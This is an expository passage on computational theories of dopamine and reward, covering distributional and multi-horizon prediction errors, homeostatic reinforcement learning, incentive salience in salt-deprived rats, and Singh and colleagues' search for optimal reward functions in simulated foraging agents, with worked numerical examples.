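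Using several discount factors makes it possible to distinguish the amount of a reward from its delay, which a single factor can confuse. With a factor of 0.5 per second, one drop of water after one second is worth 0.5, and so are four drops after three seconds. With a factor of 0.9, the values are 0.9 and 2.92. The ratio between the values from two neurons with these factors is 1.8 in the first case and 5.8 in the second, and it depends only on the delay. The brain could therefore read the delay from the ratio and then work out the amount. Masset and colleagues recovered the approximate delays from the neurons' responses in this way, but not after they shuffled which response belonged to which neuron. At every delay except the shortest, using many discount factors worked better than using one.

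Many horizons may also explain why people and animals usually discount a reward steeply over the first short delay and less steeply after that. A single fixed discount factor can't produce this pattern, because it takes off the same fraction every second. *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) showed that a group of learners with different fixed factors can. If one learner has a factor of 0.5 per second and another has 0.9, the average of the values they give a reward falls by 30% in the first second but only 12% in the sixth.

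Masset and colleagues used the same idea to explain why dopamine neurons ramp differently as a mouse approaches a reward. In a virtual corridor like the one in Kim and colleagues' experiments, activity ramped up in 53 of 90 neurons and down in 32. In the earlier maze example, value rises from 0.73 to 0.81 to 0.9, and a learner with a discount factor of 0.9 has no error. With a factor of 0.95, the error rises from 0.041 at the first place to 0.045 at the second, while with a factor of 0.8 it falls from −0.081 to −0.09.

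This explanation fails if each neuron learns a separate value with its own discount factor, because learning would then remove the errors. The main model assumes that the neurons share one value. Another version, in which they share only an expectation of when reward will come, fitted about as well.

The researchers also recorded 43 of the neurons in both tasks. These neurons' discount factors were correlated across the two tasks (*r* = 0.45), so the horizon seems to be partly a property of the cell itself. The range of factors is therefore less likely to be only a result of how the researchers fitted one set of data.

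*A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues, 2025) found that dopamine neurons in mice differ in their responses to both the size and the delay of a reward. The researchers could reconstruct a map of how much reward was likely, and when, from the neurons' response to a cue. The timing in this map was related to when the mice began to prepare for the reward, which is some evidence that the animals use such information.

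### A narrow view of the task

In all these cases, each neuron still compares its prediction with the reward the whole animal can expect. In a more complicated setting, different neurons seem to respond to different things. Ben Engelhard, Ilana Witten and colleagues recorded from the VTA of mice navigating a virtual maze. Some neurons responded to visual cues, and others to movement or to the mental demands of the task. Daw told The Transmitter that he had expected an ordinary prediction error to explain the data, but it did not.

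In 2024, Daw, Witten and colleagues proposed that each dopamine neuron calculates a prediction error from the limited information that reaches it. In simplified form, if the total value is a sum of contributions from different features, then

δᵢ = *r*/*n* + γ*V*ᵢ(next) − *V*ᵢ(current)

Here *n* is the number of neurons and *V*ᵢ is the part of the value that neuron *i* receives. Suppose one neuron receives the value of what the mouse sees, and another the value of where it is. Only the first neuron responds when a promising landmark comes into view, but both respond when the mouse gets a reward. The neurons' errors always add up to the ordinary TD error, so the brain still learns from reward in the usual way.

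This accounts for both the specialised responses to cues and the shared responses to reward. But Joshua Dudman, who worked on the learning-rate theory with Coddington, objected in The Transmitter that the model matches the general pattern of the data but not the actual numbers.

Another experiment shows more directly that a dopamine error can leave out part of a task. In *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, Liebana, Laffere and colleagues (2025) trained 40 mice to turn a wheel according to whether a striped pattern appeared on the left or the right of a screen. Of the 30 that learned the task, some learned how to respond to the pattern on each side. Others learned about only one side, say the left, and made the opposite choice whenever they did not see a pattern there. These mice were about as accurate as the rest, because there was never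 more than one pattern on the screen at a time.

A complete prediction error would reflect this accuracy, because a mouse that gets the right-hand trials correct by elimination has as much reason to expect water on them as on the left-hand trials. But in the upper outer striatum, dopamine rose in response to the pattern the mouse had linked to a choice and not to the other pattern. Water after the other pattern still caused a large response, as if it were unexpected. Increasing or decreasing dopamine release changed what the mice learned about the patterns they had linked to a choice, but the effects differed from those of changing the reward.

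The errors in this region therefore seem to depend on only some of the cues, which is consistent with the feature theory. Dopamine in the upper inner striatum hardly responded to water early in training, so Liebana and colleagues do not regard it as a reward prediction error of the same kind.

### Learning to repeat

An error about a feature still says something about reward. At the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part, dopamine seems to carry an error about the animal's own actions. Researchers recorded there while mice learned to respond differently to different sounds. Dopamine rose when the mice moved, and rose less as a movement became the usual response to a sound. This matches an action prediction error:

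error = action taken − expected tendency to take that action

Suppose a mouse turns left on hearing a high tone, and its initial tendency to do so is 0.5. An action counts as 1 if the mouse takes it, so the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.2, the tendency rises to 0.6 after the first turn, 0.68 after the second and about 0.95 after the tenth. This calculation does not use the reward signal, *r*.

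A learner with only this rule would strengthen a wrong turn as readily as a right one. In the researchers' simulations, the action error alone could not teach a mouse which turn earns water. An ordinary reward prediction error first had to make the correct turn more common, and the action error could then make that turn stable. Experiments that altered dopamine in the tail supported these separate roles, since the changes affected how strongly the mice linked a sound with an action but did not act like a change in reward.

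Marcus Stephenson-Jones, who led the research, suggests in the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Scientists discover new way brain learns* that this is how habits form. Once an animal has a settled preference for an action, it can repeat the action without working out its value. Whether such habits could replace value more generally is a separate question.

Some dopamine in the tail may serve a different purpose. The Transmitter also describes neurons there that respond to threats but not to reward and help mice learn to avoid danger. Avoiding danger fits more easily into ordinary reinforcement learning, which can treat a threat as a negative reward.

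### Surprises without reward

A reward can also be surprising because it is a different kind than expected. Suppose a rat expects chocolate milk and gets banana milk, which it likes just as much. The value has not changed, so the TD error is zero, but dopamine neurons still respond to such changes. In *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors and learning associative information*, Kahnt and Schoenbaum (2025) review studies in rats and humans and conclude that dopamine signals contain information beyond a single overall value.

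The signal could still be based on value. If the brain keeps a separate value for each kind of reward, as *Reward Bases* proposes, getting banana milk instead of the expected chocolate milk produces an error of +1 in the banana channel and −1 in the chocolate channel. Because dopamine neurons can raise their firing much more than they can lower it, a researcher who measures both channels together might see a burst. A stricter test needs events that bring no reward of any kind.

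In sensory preconditioning, a rat first experiences pairs of cues without food, with A followed by B and C followed by D. Then B comes with food, and D comes without it. Finally, the rat experiences A and C, each alone. If it looks for food more during A than during C, it must have learned in the first stage that A leads to B, even though B was worth nothing at the time.

In 2017, Melissa Sharpe and colleagues used optogenetics in rats to show that brief dopamine activity is necessary and sufficient for this kind of learning between cues. But the dopamine might not have signalled an error; it might only have made the rats more attentive or allowed learning to happen. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, therefore measured dopamine release during the first stage, when there was no food.

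Fluorescent sensors measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and the upper inner striatum of 14 rats. At first, all four cues caused similar rises in dopamine. The responses faded as the cues became familiar, but those to B and D faded faster and further. A prediction error would follow this pattern, since the rats could predict B and D from the cues before them. Later, when the rats received food, the same regions also showed ordinary reward prediction errors.

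Two further groups helped to separate prediction from familiarity:

- After training five rats, the researchers reversed the order of each pair. The responses to B and D, which now came without warning, returned immediately, although the rats had heard these cues as often as the others.
- For six other rats, they swapped the partners, so that D followed A and B followed C. Dopamine rose again, but more slowly, over one to three seconds. The rats had evidently learned which cue to expect, and not just that some second cue was coming.

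New sounds might be rewarding in themselves because they could carry useful information. The rats had collected food pellets in the apparatus before the experiment, so they might also have hoped that any sound meant food. Costa and colleagues reply that rats will not work to obtain cues trained in this way. They add that if A and C had been rewarding, the responses to them should have grown during training, as the response to B did once B came with food.

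In the final test, rats with normal brains looked for food more during A than during C, but their dopamine rose about equally for both. This was surprising because earlier recordings, also described in *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, had found that dopamine neurons fire more to A. The sensors measure the combined release from many nerve endings, so they may have missed a small difference. For the same reason, they can show that something surprising happened, but not how dopamine would signal to the rest of the brain which cue was missing or unexpected.

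### Which findings break the reward model?

If dopamine teaches only value, an event that changes no value should produce no error, however many values the brain keeps. This gives a fairly clear test. Predictions that differ in optimism or time horizon, or that cover only part of the task, fit the account because they are all about reward. Errors about actions and neutral cues do not fit, because the predictions behind them are not about reward.

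| Finding | Does it fit a model with many values? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Different optimism or horizons | Yes | The same differences in response to events with no value, such as the loudness of a meaningless tone |
| Errors about separate features | Yes | Errors that persist for features that never help to predict reward |
| Errors about the kind of reward | Yes, if each kind has its own value | A response to a swap between two foods when the animal wants neither |
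| Errors about actions | No | A signal that changes with the size of the reward while the animal's choices stay the same |
| Errors about neutral cues | No | Evidence that the cues are rewarding, or no such errors in rats that have never found food in the apparatus |

Dudhabhate and Costa make much the same distinction. They think that parallel values can account for many of the awkward results, but that learning without any reward requires a different framework. Costa also led the study of neutral cues, so it would help if a laboratory committed to the reward theory repeated it. Costa and colleagues accept that their results are broadly compatible with a signal of salience (how much an event stands out), but they argue that salience in this sense also depends on prediction errors.

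Classifying a finding as evidence about reward does not make the theory behind it correct. Every added channel gives a model more ways to fit the data, just as a free choice of state representation does. One safeguard is to measure a neuron's properties in one task and use them to predict its behaviour in another. Masset and colleagues estimated neurons' discount factors in the virtual corridor and used them to recover the delays in the odour task. Dabney and colleagues showed that neurons' optimism was consistent within a task, but did not test whether an optimistic neuron stays optimistic when the task changes.

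## How the body's needs become reward

In the formula for the TD error, the reward signal *r* is a number that the learner receives. A programmer can decide that a drop of juice is worth 1, but an animal's brain has to work out the juice's value, which should depend on whether the animal is thirsty. One long-standing proposal is that things are rewarding because they satisfy a bodily need.

### Hull's drive reduction

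In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull argued that a bodily need creates a drive, and that animals learn to repeat actions that reduce the drive. This became the dominant theory of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s. It explains why food rewards a hungry rat more than a full one, but several facts count against it.

Animals often eat tasty food when they are already full, and they seek out saccharin, which has no calories and so does not reduce any need. Food injected into a vein reduces their need for food, yet they do not find it rewarding. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space before they eat, although exploring does not reduce their hunger.

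Animals also respond to needs that have not arisen yet. Alcohol lowers a rat's body temperature. In a 1980 experiment, rats received an alcohol injection each day after a distinctive cue, and over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm up in advance. Hull's theory cannot explain this, because the rats' temperature was normal when the cue came, so warming up could only increase the drive.

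### Reward as a fall in drive

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, revived Hull's idea by combining it with reinforcement learning. They treat the body as a set of variables, such as temperature, glucose and water, each with a setpoint. Drive is the distance between the body's present state and its setpoints, and reward is the amount by which drive falls:

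*r* = drive before − drive after

Suppose drive is the square of the distance from the setpoint, the setpoint for water is 10, and a rat drinks 2 units.

| Water level before | Drive before | Water level after | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 6 | 16 | 20 |
| 8 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 12 | 4 | −4 |

The same drink is worth five times as much to a very thirsty rat as to a slightly thirsty one, and it is a punishment for a rat that has had enough. Each extra unit is also worth less than the one before. For the rat at 4, the first unit is worth 11 and the second 9. A guaranteed drink of 2 units, worth 20, is therefore better than an even chance of 4 units or nothing, which is worth 16 on average. Keramati and Gutkin see this caution as a point in favour of the theory, because even an unlikely large deviation could kill an animal.

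The full formula covers several needs at once:

drive = (|*s*₁ − *h*₁|ⁿ + |*s*₂ − *h*₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/*m*)

Here *h*₁ is the level of the first variable and *s*₁ is its setpoint, while *n* and *m* determine how much large deviations count. If *n* is 4 and *m* is 2, the drive for water alone is still the squared distance, so a rat that is 2 units short of water gets a reward of 4 for drinking 2 units, as in the table. But if the rat is also 4 units short of food, the same drink lowers its total drive only from about 16.5 to 16, a reward of about 0.5. One strong need therefore makes satisfying another less rewarding, which fits observations such as hunger suppressing sexual behaviour. The formula assumes that the brain can measure all these needs on one scale.

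Hull's theory also has difficulty with secondary rewards, such as the click of a feeder, because they don't reduce any need. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, an animal learns to value the click because it predicts a fall in drive.

### When seeking reward keeps the body stable

Keramati and Gutkin proved that if an animal discounts future reward, the behaviour that brings it the most reward also keeps its body closest to the setpoints over time. Let *D*₀ be the drive at the start, and *D*₁, *D*₂ and so on the drive after each step. The discounted sum of rewards is

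(*D*₀ − *D*₁) + γ(*D*₁ − *D*₂) + γ²(*D*₂ − *D*₃) + …

which we can rearrange as

*D*₀ − (1 − γ)(*D*₁ + γ*D*₂ + γ²*D*₃ + …)

The animal cannot change *D*₀, and the last bracket is the discounted total of its future deviations. When γ is below 1, the animal can therefore increase its reward only by reducing that total. The proof compares courses of action that all end at the setpoint.

When γ is 1, all the drives between the first and the last cancel out, so the total reward doesn't depend on the route. Suppose a rat with a water level of 4 can either drink 6 units now, or let its level fall to 2 and then drink 8. Without discounting, both plans bring a total reward of 36. With γ at 0.9, drinking now is still worth 36, but waiting is worth −28 + 0.9 × 64 = 29.6. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals must discount future rewards to keep their bodies stable.

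That conclusion depends on defining reward as a fall in drive. If the reward at each moment were instead the negative of the current drive, the rat would do better by drinking now, even without discounting. The proof also concerns optimal behaviour, which an animal may never learn. It assumes that the animal correctly estimates how food and drink will affect its body.

The theory explains why the rats warmed up before the alcohol took effect. Warming up increases the drive a little at first but prevents a larger increase later, so it brings more reward over the whole day. In simulations, Keramati and Gutkin's model gradually learned to warm up in advance.

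### Reward before digestion

Water takes time to reach the blood, yet dopamine neurons respond to an unexpected drink almost at once. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain uses taste and other sensations in the mouth to estimate how much each mouthful will reduce drive, and computes the reward from this estimate. Saccharin would then be rewarding to a hungry animal because it tastes like sugar. Food injected into a vein would not be rewarding because the animal never tastes it.

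Defining reward as a fall in drive does not explain why a full animal carries on eating. At the setpoint, any more food should be a punishment, and food that tastes richer should be a greater one. Keramati and Gutkin therefore give very tasty food a bonus, *T*, that does not depend on need. If the table described food and *T* were 4, eating 2 more units at the setpoint would give a reward of −4 + 4 = 0, and the animal would behave as if its setpoint were 11. With the bonus, the model reproduces overeating, but some of the reward no longer comes from a fall in drive.

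Experiments have given conflicting results on whether an animal has to taste a drink to learn from it. In 1969 McFarland gave thirsty animals a key to peck for water. Animals that received the water in their mouths learned to peck the key, but those that received it directly in their stomachs did not. *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, however, describes an experiment that separated the effects of fluid in the mouth from its later effects on the body. Rehydration alone could produce strong learning, and this learning required dopamine neurons in the VTA. The brain may therefore correct its first estimate of a drink once the water rehydrates the body.

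Liu, Namkung and colleagues (2026), in *A learned oral signal drives long-lasting thirst satiation*, found evidence of such correction in the neurons that promote thirst. They let animals drink but prevented their bodies from absorbing the water. The thirst neurons still became less active, in proportion to the amount the animals drank, and stayed that way for tens of minutes. The effect faded after repeated sham drinking, so the animals must have learned how much relief to expect from water. If these neurons represent drive, then drive depends partly on this learned prediction.

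### How need changes the dopamine response

If the brain computes reward from need, the same drink should produce different dopamine responses in thirsty and sated animals. *Dopamine dynamics in nucleus accumbens across reward-based learning* reports that water caused a large, rapid rise in dopamine in thirsty mice and a much smaller one in sated mice. Need also changes the response to cues. In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, mice heard one tone for food and another for water in the same session, and their dopamine neurons' responses depended on whether the mice were short of food or water.

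These changes can occur without new experience of the cue. In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024) let rats eat until they were full and then presented a cue for food. The cue triggered less dopamine release than before, although the rats had not experienced it with the food since their meal.

Dopamine neurons could receive information about the body's needs through several signals. Ghrelin, a hormone associated with hunger, makes them more active, while leptin and insulin, which reflect the body's stores of fat and carbohydrate, make them less active. Neurons in the lateral hypothalamus carry information about hydration to the VTA, where many dopamine neurons become less active when an animal is dehydrated and more active when it rehydrates.

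Dopamine neurons also respond differently to the taste of salt when an animal lacks sodium, according to *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* explains such responses with a theory like Keramati and Gutkin's. However, blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens affected how much water the animals drank but not their appetite for salt. A dopamine response can therefore reflect a need without causing the behaviour that satisfies it.

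Not all needs work in the same way. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* reports that stimulating hunger neurons before food is available makes mice eat more later, but stimulating thirst neurons for an hour before water is available has no such effect on drinking. The idea that a drive depends only on the body's present state fits the thirst result better than the hunger result.

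### The lever that predicted salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether a new need could make rats approach something they had learned to avoid. They trained 12 rats with three levers that slid out of the wall. One lever came before a squirt in the mouth of water about three times as salty as seawater, a second came before sugar water, and a third predicted nothing. The rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

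After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the effects of sodium deficiency, which the rats had never experienced. The next day they presented the levers without any salt or sugar. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached it, sniffed it and nibbled it, although they had not tasted the salty water since the injection. Their responses to the other two levers did not change significantly, so the drugs had not made all the levers attractive. Once the rats' sodium returned to normal, the salt lever lost most of its attraction.

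Stored values cannot produce this change. Suppose the salt lever's value had settled at −1. A TD learner changes a value only when it experiences an error, and the rats had experienced neither the lever nor the salty water since training, so the value would still be −1. Presenting the lever without salt would slowly bring the value back to 0, but not above it. Adding the lack of sodium to the state representation does not help, because the rat would then have no stored value for the lever in its new condition, and so no reason to approach it.

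Berridge and colleagues had already proposed, in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, that the body's state can change the effect of a learned value at the moment an animal meets a cue. In a simplified version,

motivation = learned value + log κ

where κ (kappa) is 1 in the state in which the animal learned and rises with need. If the learned value is −1 and κ rises to 7.4, whose natural logarithm is about 2, the motivation becomes +1. But κ must rise for the salt lever and not for the sugar lever, so the rat has to remember which taste each lever predicts.

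A rat with such a memory could use model-based learning, but Dayan and Berridge (2014) point out in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* that ordinary planning would also struggle here, because the rat would have only unpleasant memories of the salty water's taste. The rat also needs a way to judge that taste by its present needs, including a need it has never had before. Keramati and Gutkin's theory could provide a way if the rat's brain already treats a salty taste as a sign of sodium. The brain could then calculate that salt would now reduce drive.

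It is less clear whether rats can use this ability to choose actions that earn a reward, since nibbling the lever earned them nothing. In some earlier experiments that Robinson and Berridge cite, rats that lacked sodium did not work for salt until they had tasted it in that state. In others, the rats immediately pressed a lever more if it had previously delivered salt.

In separate rats, the researchers found that a marker of recent neural activity in the VTA rose to several times its usual level when rats that needed sodium were presented with the salt lever. According to Dayan and Berridge, the need alone did not significantly increase it. This fits a role for dopamine, but the marker does not show which type of neuron was active or whether the activity made the rats approach the lever.

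### A separate value for each need

*Reward Bases*, the model with a separate value for each kind of reward, offers a way to explain the salt result without planning. The animal weights these values by its current needs:

*V* = *m*₁*V*₁ + *m*₂*V*₂ + …

Here *V*₁ is the value for one kind of reward, such as food, and *m*₁ is its weight, or how much the animal wants that kind now. Suppose the salt lever has a value of 1 for saltiness and 0 for sweetness, and the sugar lever has the opposite values. If a normal rat's weights are −1 for saltiness and 1 for sweetness, the salt lever is worth −1 and the sugar lever 1. When a lack of sodium changes the weight for saltiness to 1, the worth of the salt lever immediately rises to 1, and that of the sugar lever stays at 1.

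The rat must therefore keep track of saltiness before it has ever needed salt. This is plausible for a few things that matter for survival, but less so for every food an animal might eat. Yet Robke and colleagues found that a cue triggered less dopamine release even when the rats were tired of only one food. To explain this, the model would need separate values for individual foods, or the rats would need to remember which food the cue predicted.

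Animals also seem to learn less about rewards they do not need. In one experiment, researchers trained animals on a cue for food while the animals were full. In later tests, the animals' dopamine neurons responded to the food but not to the cue, as if they had learned nothing about it. The model can reproduce this if need scales the prediction error as well as the value. But then an animal with enough sodium should learn little about where to find salt, unless the taste is unpleasant enough to drive learning itself.

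If the brain keeps a separate value for each kind of reward, some dopamine neurons should respond more to one kind than to another. Beren Millidge and colleagues, who proposed the model, tested this with existing recordings of 19 dopamine neurons from one monkey as it looked at pictures that predicted different amounts of juice or banana. In 7 of the neurons, the response depended on the kind of reward as well as on how much the monkey liked it. One neuron fired less than usual at the picture for the largest amount of banana, the monkey's second-favourite reward. Most of the neurons seemed to respond to a mixture of the two kinds. The evidence is limited, but Millidge and colleagues knew of no other published experiment that had recorded dopamine neurons' responses to cues for different kinds of reward.

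### Dopamine and the body's energy

Cohen and Atzil (2026), in *A metabolic framework for reward*, base reward on the energy the body spends. They propose that dopamine mobilises the body's resources, for example by making an animal breathe faster, and that opioids, including the body's own morphine-like chemicals, calm this response. They define the metabolic effort of a response as how far it rises above its baseline, added up over time. Rising effort motivates the animal to act, and falling effort brings relief.

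An animal learns to repeat whatever lowers the effort of regulating its body. Suppose that dealing with the sugar from a meal first takes 30 units of effort. If the animal learns to release insulin before it eats and the effort falls to 18, the gain is 12. This effort resembles the total deviation in Keramati and Gutkin's proof, but dopamine has a different role here. A burst of dopamine would signal an unexpected rise in effort, and what happens in the body afterwards would provide the reinforcement.

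Cohen and Atzil review evidence that dopamine generally stimulates breathing, digestion and the immune system, while opioids suppress them. They list exceptions, such as opioids that make animals eat more and dopamine that suppresses immune responses. Even without these exceptions, the evidence would not rule out that dopamine signals prediction errors, because it could have different functions in the gut and the striatum.

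This account has more difficulty explaining why animals repeat an action when stimulating their dopamine neurons after it produces a brief burst of dopamine, since the burst satisfies no bodily need. If dopamine makes the body use more energy, Cohen and Atzil need to show that these animals then feel enough relief to make them repeat the action. Researchers could test this by measuring the animals' energy use after each burst.

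### Rewards without an obvious setpoint

Keramati and Gutkin limit their theory to rewards that help regulate some bodily variable, and they leave social rewards and novelty as unsolved problems. Sex is one such problem, because an animal that never mates can keep its temperature, water and glucose close to their setpoints. Parenting is even harder to explain, because a mother that feeds her young gives up energy and water her own body could use, and some parents risk their lives for their offspring. Play also uses energy without correcting any known deficit.

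Cohen and Atzil try to extend their account to social behaviour. They note that human and rodent mothers release dopamine in response to their offspring, and that animals also release it during sex and aggression. They argue that social encounters disturb the body, so animals learn to value whatever helps them recover. This might explain why contact with a familiar companion is calming, but it does not explain why a mother rat returns to her pups if she could avoid the disturbance by staying away.

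The homeostatic theory could explain play by giving it a setpoint, so that an animal plays whenever it has played too little. But unless researchers can measure that shortage independently, the setpoint only restates the fact that animals play. For water, they can measure how concentrated an animal's blood is and use this to predict how much it will drink. Natural selection presumably shaped the setpoints for water and salt, and it could also have made play, sex and parenting rewarding directly, without tying them to any shortage in the body.

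## How natural selection shapes reward functions

If selection can make anything rewarding that helps an animal leave offspring, then play, sex and parenting can be rewarding without a setpoint. It is less obvious why animals have so many separate rewards. The simplest reward function would produce a reward signal only for each surviving descendant, making reward identical to fitness.

### Why offspring make a poor reward

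An animal with that reward function would learn very little. In many species, most of the young die before they breed, so they would never get a reward signal. For the rest, the signal would come too late. A rat gives birth about three weeks after mating, so it would have to connect the birth with choices it made weeks earlier. Even with a discount factor of 0.9 per second, the higher of the estimates from mice, a reward two minutes away keeps only about three millionths of its value.

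The signal can also be useless to the animal that receives it. A Pacific salmon dies soon after it spawns, so it has no time to use what it learned from spawning. An animal killed by a predator cannot learn from the attack, though few events affect fitness more. More generally, Nolfi and Floreano write in *Learning and evolution* that what happens to an animal during its life reveals its fitness only very indirectly.

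Singh and colleagues quote the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who argue that a reward based only on the number of descendants would work best for an agent that fully understood how the world works. An agent without that understanding does better if it also values intermediate steps, such as eating and having sex.

Natural selection can favour rewards for useful intermediate steps because it acts on the results of whole lives. A stronger reward signal from sweet food can therefore spread through a population of rats without any rat learning why sweet food is good for it.

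### One search inside another

Singh and colleagues turned this idea into a formal definition, which they call the optimal reward framework. It can be set out as a procedure:

1. Choose a candidate reward function.
2. Give it to a newborn learner, and put the learner in an environment picked at random.
3. Let the learner adjust its behaviour for a lifetime, using only its reward signals.
4. Score that life by its fitness, which the learner never sees.
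5. Repeat this in many environments, and take the average score.
6. Compare the averages for all the candidates, and keep the best.

In symbols, the optimal reward function *r*\* is

*r*\* = arg max over *r* in *R* of 𝔼[*F*(*h*)], with *e* ~ *P* and *h* ~ ⟨*A*(*r*), *e*⟩

Here *R* is the set of candidate reward functions, *P* describes how common each environment *e* is, and *h* is the history of one life of learner *A* in that environment with reward function *r*. *F* gives the fitness of that life, 𝔼 means the average, and "arg max" picks the candidate with the highest average fitness.

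The learner's search for good behaviour (step 3) takes place inside a larger search for a good reward function. This outer search can build in only what is useful across environments, such as a reward for eating, so each learner has to find out for itself where food is.

The set *R* always includes reward functions based only on fitness, so by definition the best candidate does at least as well as they do. This is not evidence about animals. Experiments are needed to show whether another reward function does better, by how much, and what it rewards. The results also depend on the learner, since a reward function that suits a slow learner may not suit a fast one.

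### A penalty for thirst

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) tested an early version of the framework on a simulated agent that needs food and water. The agent lives on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by one for every time step it is not hungry. Drinking does not directly raise fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. After a drink, the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each time step.

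The researchers compared 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best one gave −0.05 when the agent was both hungry and thirsty, but only −0.01 when it was just hungry. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one included some penalty for thirst. Performance peaked when thirst lowered the reward by 0.04. When being free of thirst was too rewarding, the agent neglected to eat.

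An agent without this penalty could still learn to value water as a secondary reward, because drinking lets it eat. The inborn penalty saves the agent from having to learn this in every new life. Selection could have made the body's other needs rewarding in the same way, as a shortcut to fitness.

### Boxes that stay empty for half a lifetime

Thirst is obviously connected with eating. Singh and colleagues (2010) tested whether the same kind of search would produce a reward for something more like play. They used the same grid, divided by walls into four rooms with gaps between them. Two boxes stood in two of the four corners, which allowed six layouts, and each agent kept the same layout for life.

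A closed box contained food. When the agent opened the box, it stayed half-open for one step and then opened fully, letting the food escape. The agent therefore had to eat on the step right after opening it. An open box had a 10% chance of closing at each step. Each meal increased the agent's fitness by one and kept the agent full for one step.

The agents learned by a standard model-free method, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step. Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on whether the agent was hungry and on the state of the two boxes, but not on the agent's location. In the "constant" condition, agents lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always held food. In the "step" condition, they lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000.

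The best reward function beat the best fitness-based one in both conditions. The table shows the reward for each state.

| State of agent and boxes | Constant: best | Constant: fitness-based | Step: best | Step: fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Full, one open, one closed | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
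| Hungry, one half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

A box is half-open only immediately after the agent opens it, so the two rows with half-open boxes show the reward for opening one. In the constant condition this reward is positive. In the step condition it is slightly negative, but higher than the −0.05 for any other hungry state. An agent that opens a box once every ten steps gets a total of −0.46 over those steps, compared with −0.50 if it never opens one.

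This small difference matters during the 10,000 steps without food. With the fitness-based reward function, the agent receives −0.01 at each step whatever it does. The value of every action approaches −0.01/(1 − 0.99) = −1, so the agent has no reason to prefer the boxes to an empty corner. With the best reward function, the agent learns where the boxes are and how to reach and open them, so it can start eating as soon as food appears.

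The best reward function also gives a higher reward for eating when both boxes are open, which favours eating from one box soon after opening the other. Agents that learned from it ran back and forth between the boxes, while those with the fitness-based function mostly waited beside one box for it to close. Running was the better strategy because an open box took ten steps to close on average, and the trip between boxes was usually shorter. With some other reward functions, agents kept both boxes open even more of the time but failed to stop and eat.

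A primary reward for opening boxes lasts for life, which gives it an advantage over the seemingly simpler option of an inborn expectation that boxes are good. In the agents, that expectation would take the form of high starting values for opening boxes. Learning overwrites starting values, so 10,000 steps of empty boxes could wipe them out before the food arrived. A lasting primary reward also fits the observation that exploration stays rewarding in animals after a secondary reward would have faded.

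Negative rewards also encourage the agent to try new things. All the agents' learned values start close to zero, so if every hungry step brings a small loss, whatever the agent has already tried soon looks worse than what it has not. Fitness-based functions that gave exactly zero for hungry states lacked this effect and did much worse than the ones in the table. How well a reward function works therefore depends partly on the learner's starting values, which have nothing to do with boxes or food.

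### A worm the agent cannot see

The agent's limitations matter even more in the 2010 paper's second experiment. A simulated bird lives in three short corridors, with a worm at the far end of one of them. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird can see a worm only when they are both on the same square.

This agent is model-based, but its state includes only its position, its hunger and whether a worm is on its square. The state leaves out where the bird has just been, so the model cannot represent that a worm never reappears where the bird last ate.

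The candidate reward functions had two parts:

*r* = β_F × (1 if full, otherwise 0) + β_c × (1 − 1/*c*)

*c* is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The second bracket is 0.5 if that was two steps ago and 0.99 if it was a hundred steps ago. A positive β_c therefore rewards the bird for doing things it has not done recently. The researchers searched for the best combination of β_F and β_c and tested it in lives of 10,000 steps.

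| Reward function | β_F (food) | β_c (not done recently) | Worms eaten per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for food usually ate one worm and then failed to find more. Its model predicted more food where it had eaten before, but no worm could appear there until the bird had eaten the next one somewhere else. A bird that moved at random did better because it kept moving. The best reward function put most of its weight on doing something new, which led the bird to search the corridors systematically. That bird ate about 375 times as many worms as the one rewarded only for food.

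The size of this advantage reflects how badly the planner suited its world. A bird that remembered which corridors it had just checked could have found worms efficiently with a reward for food alone. Singh and colleagues accept this as part of their explanation, in which a major function of intrinsic rewards is to make up for a learner's limits, such as a short life or an incomplete view of its surroundings. An animal with unlimited time and a perfect state representation would not need intrinsic rewards.

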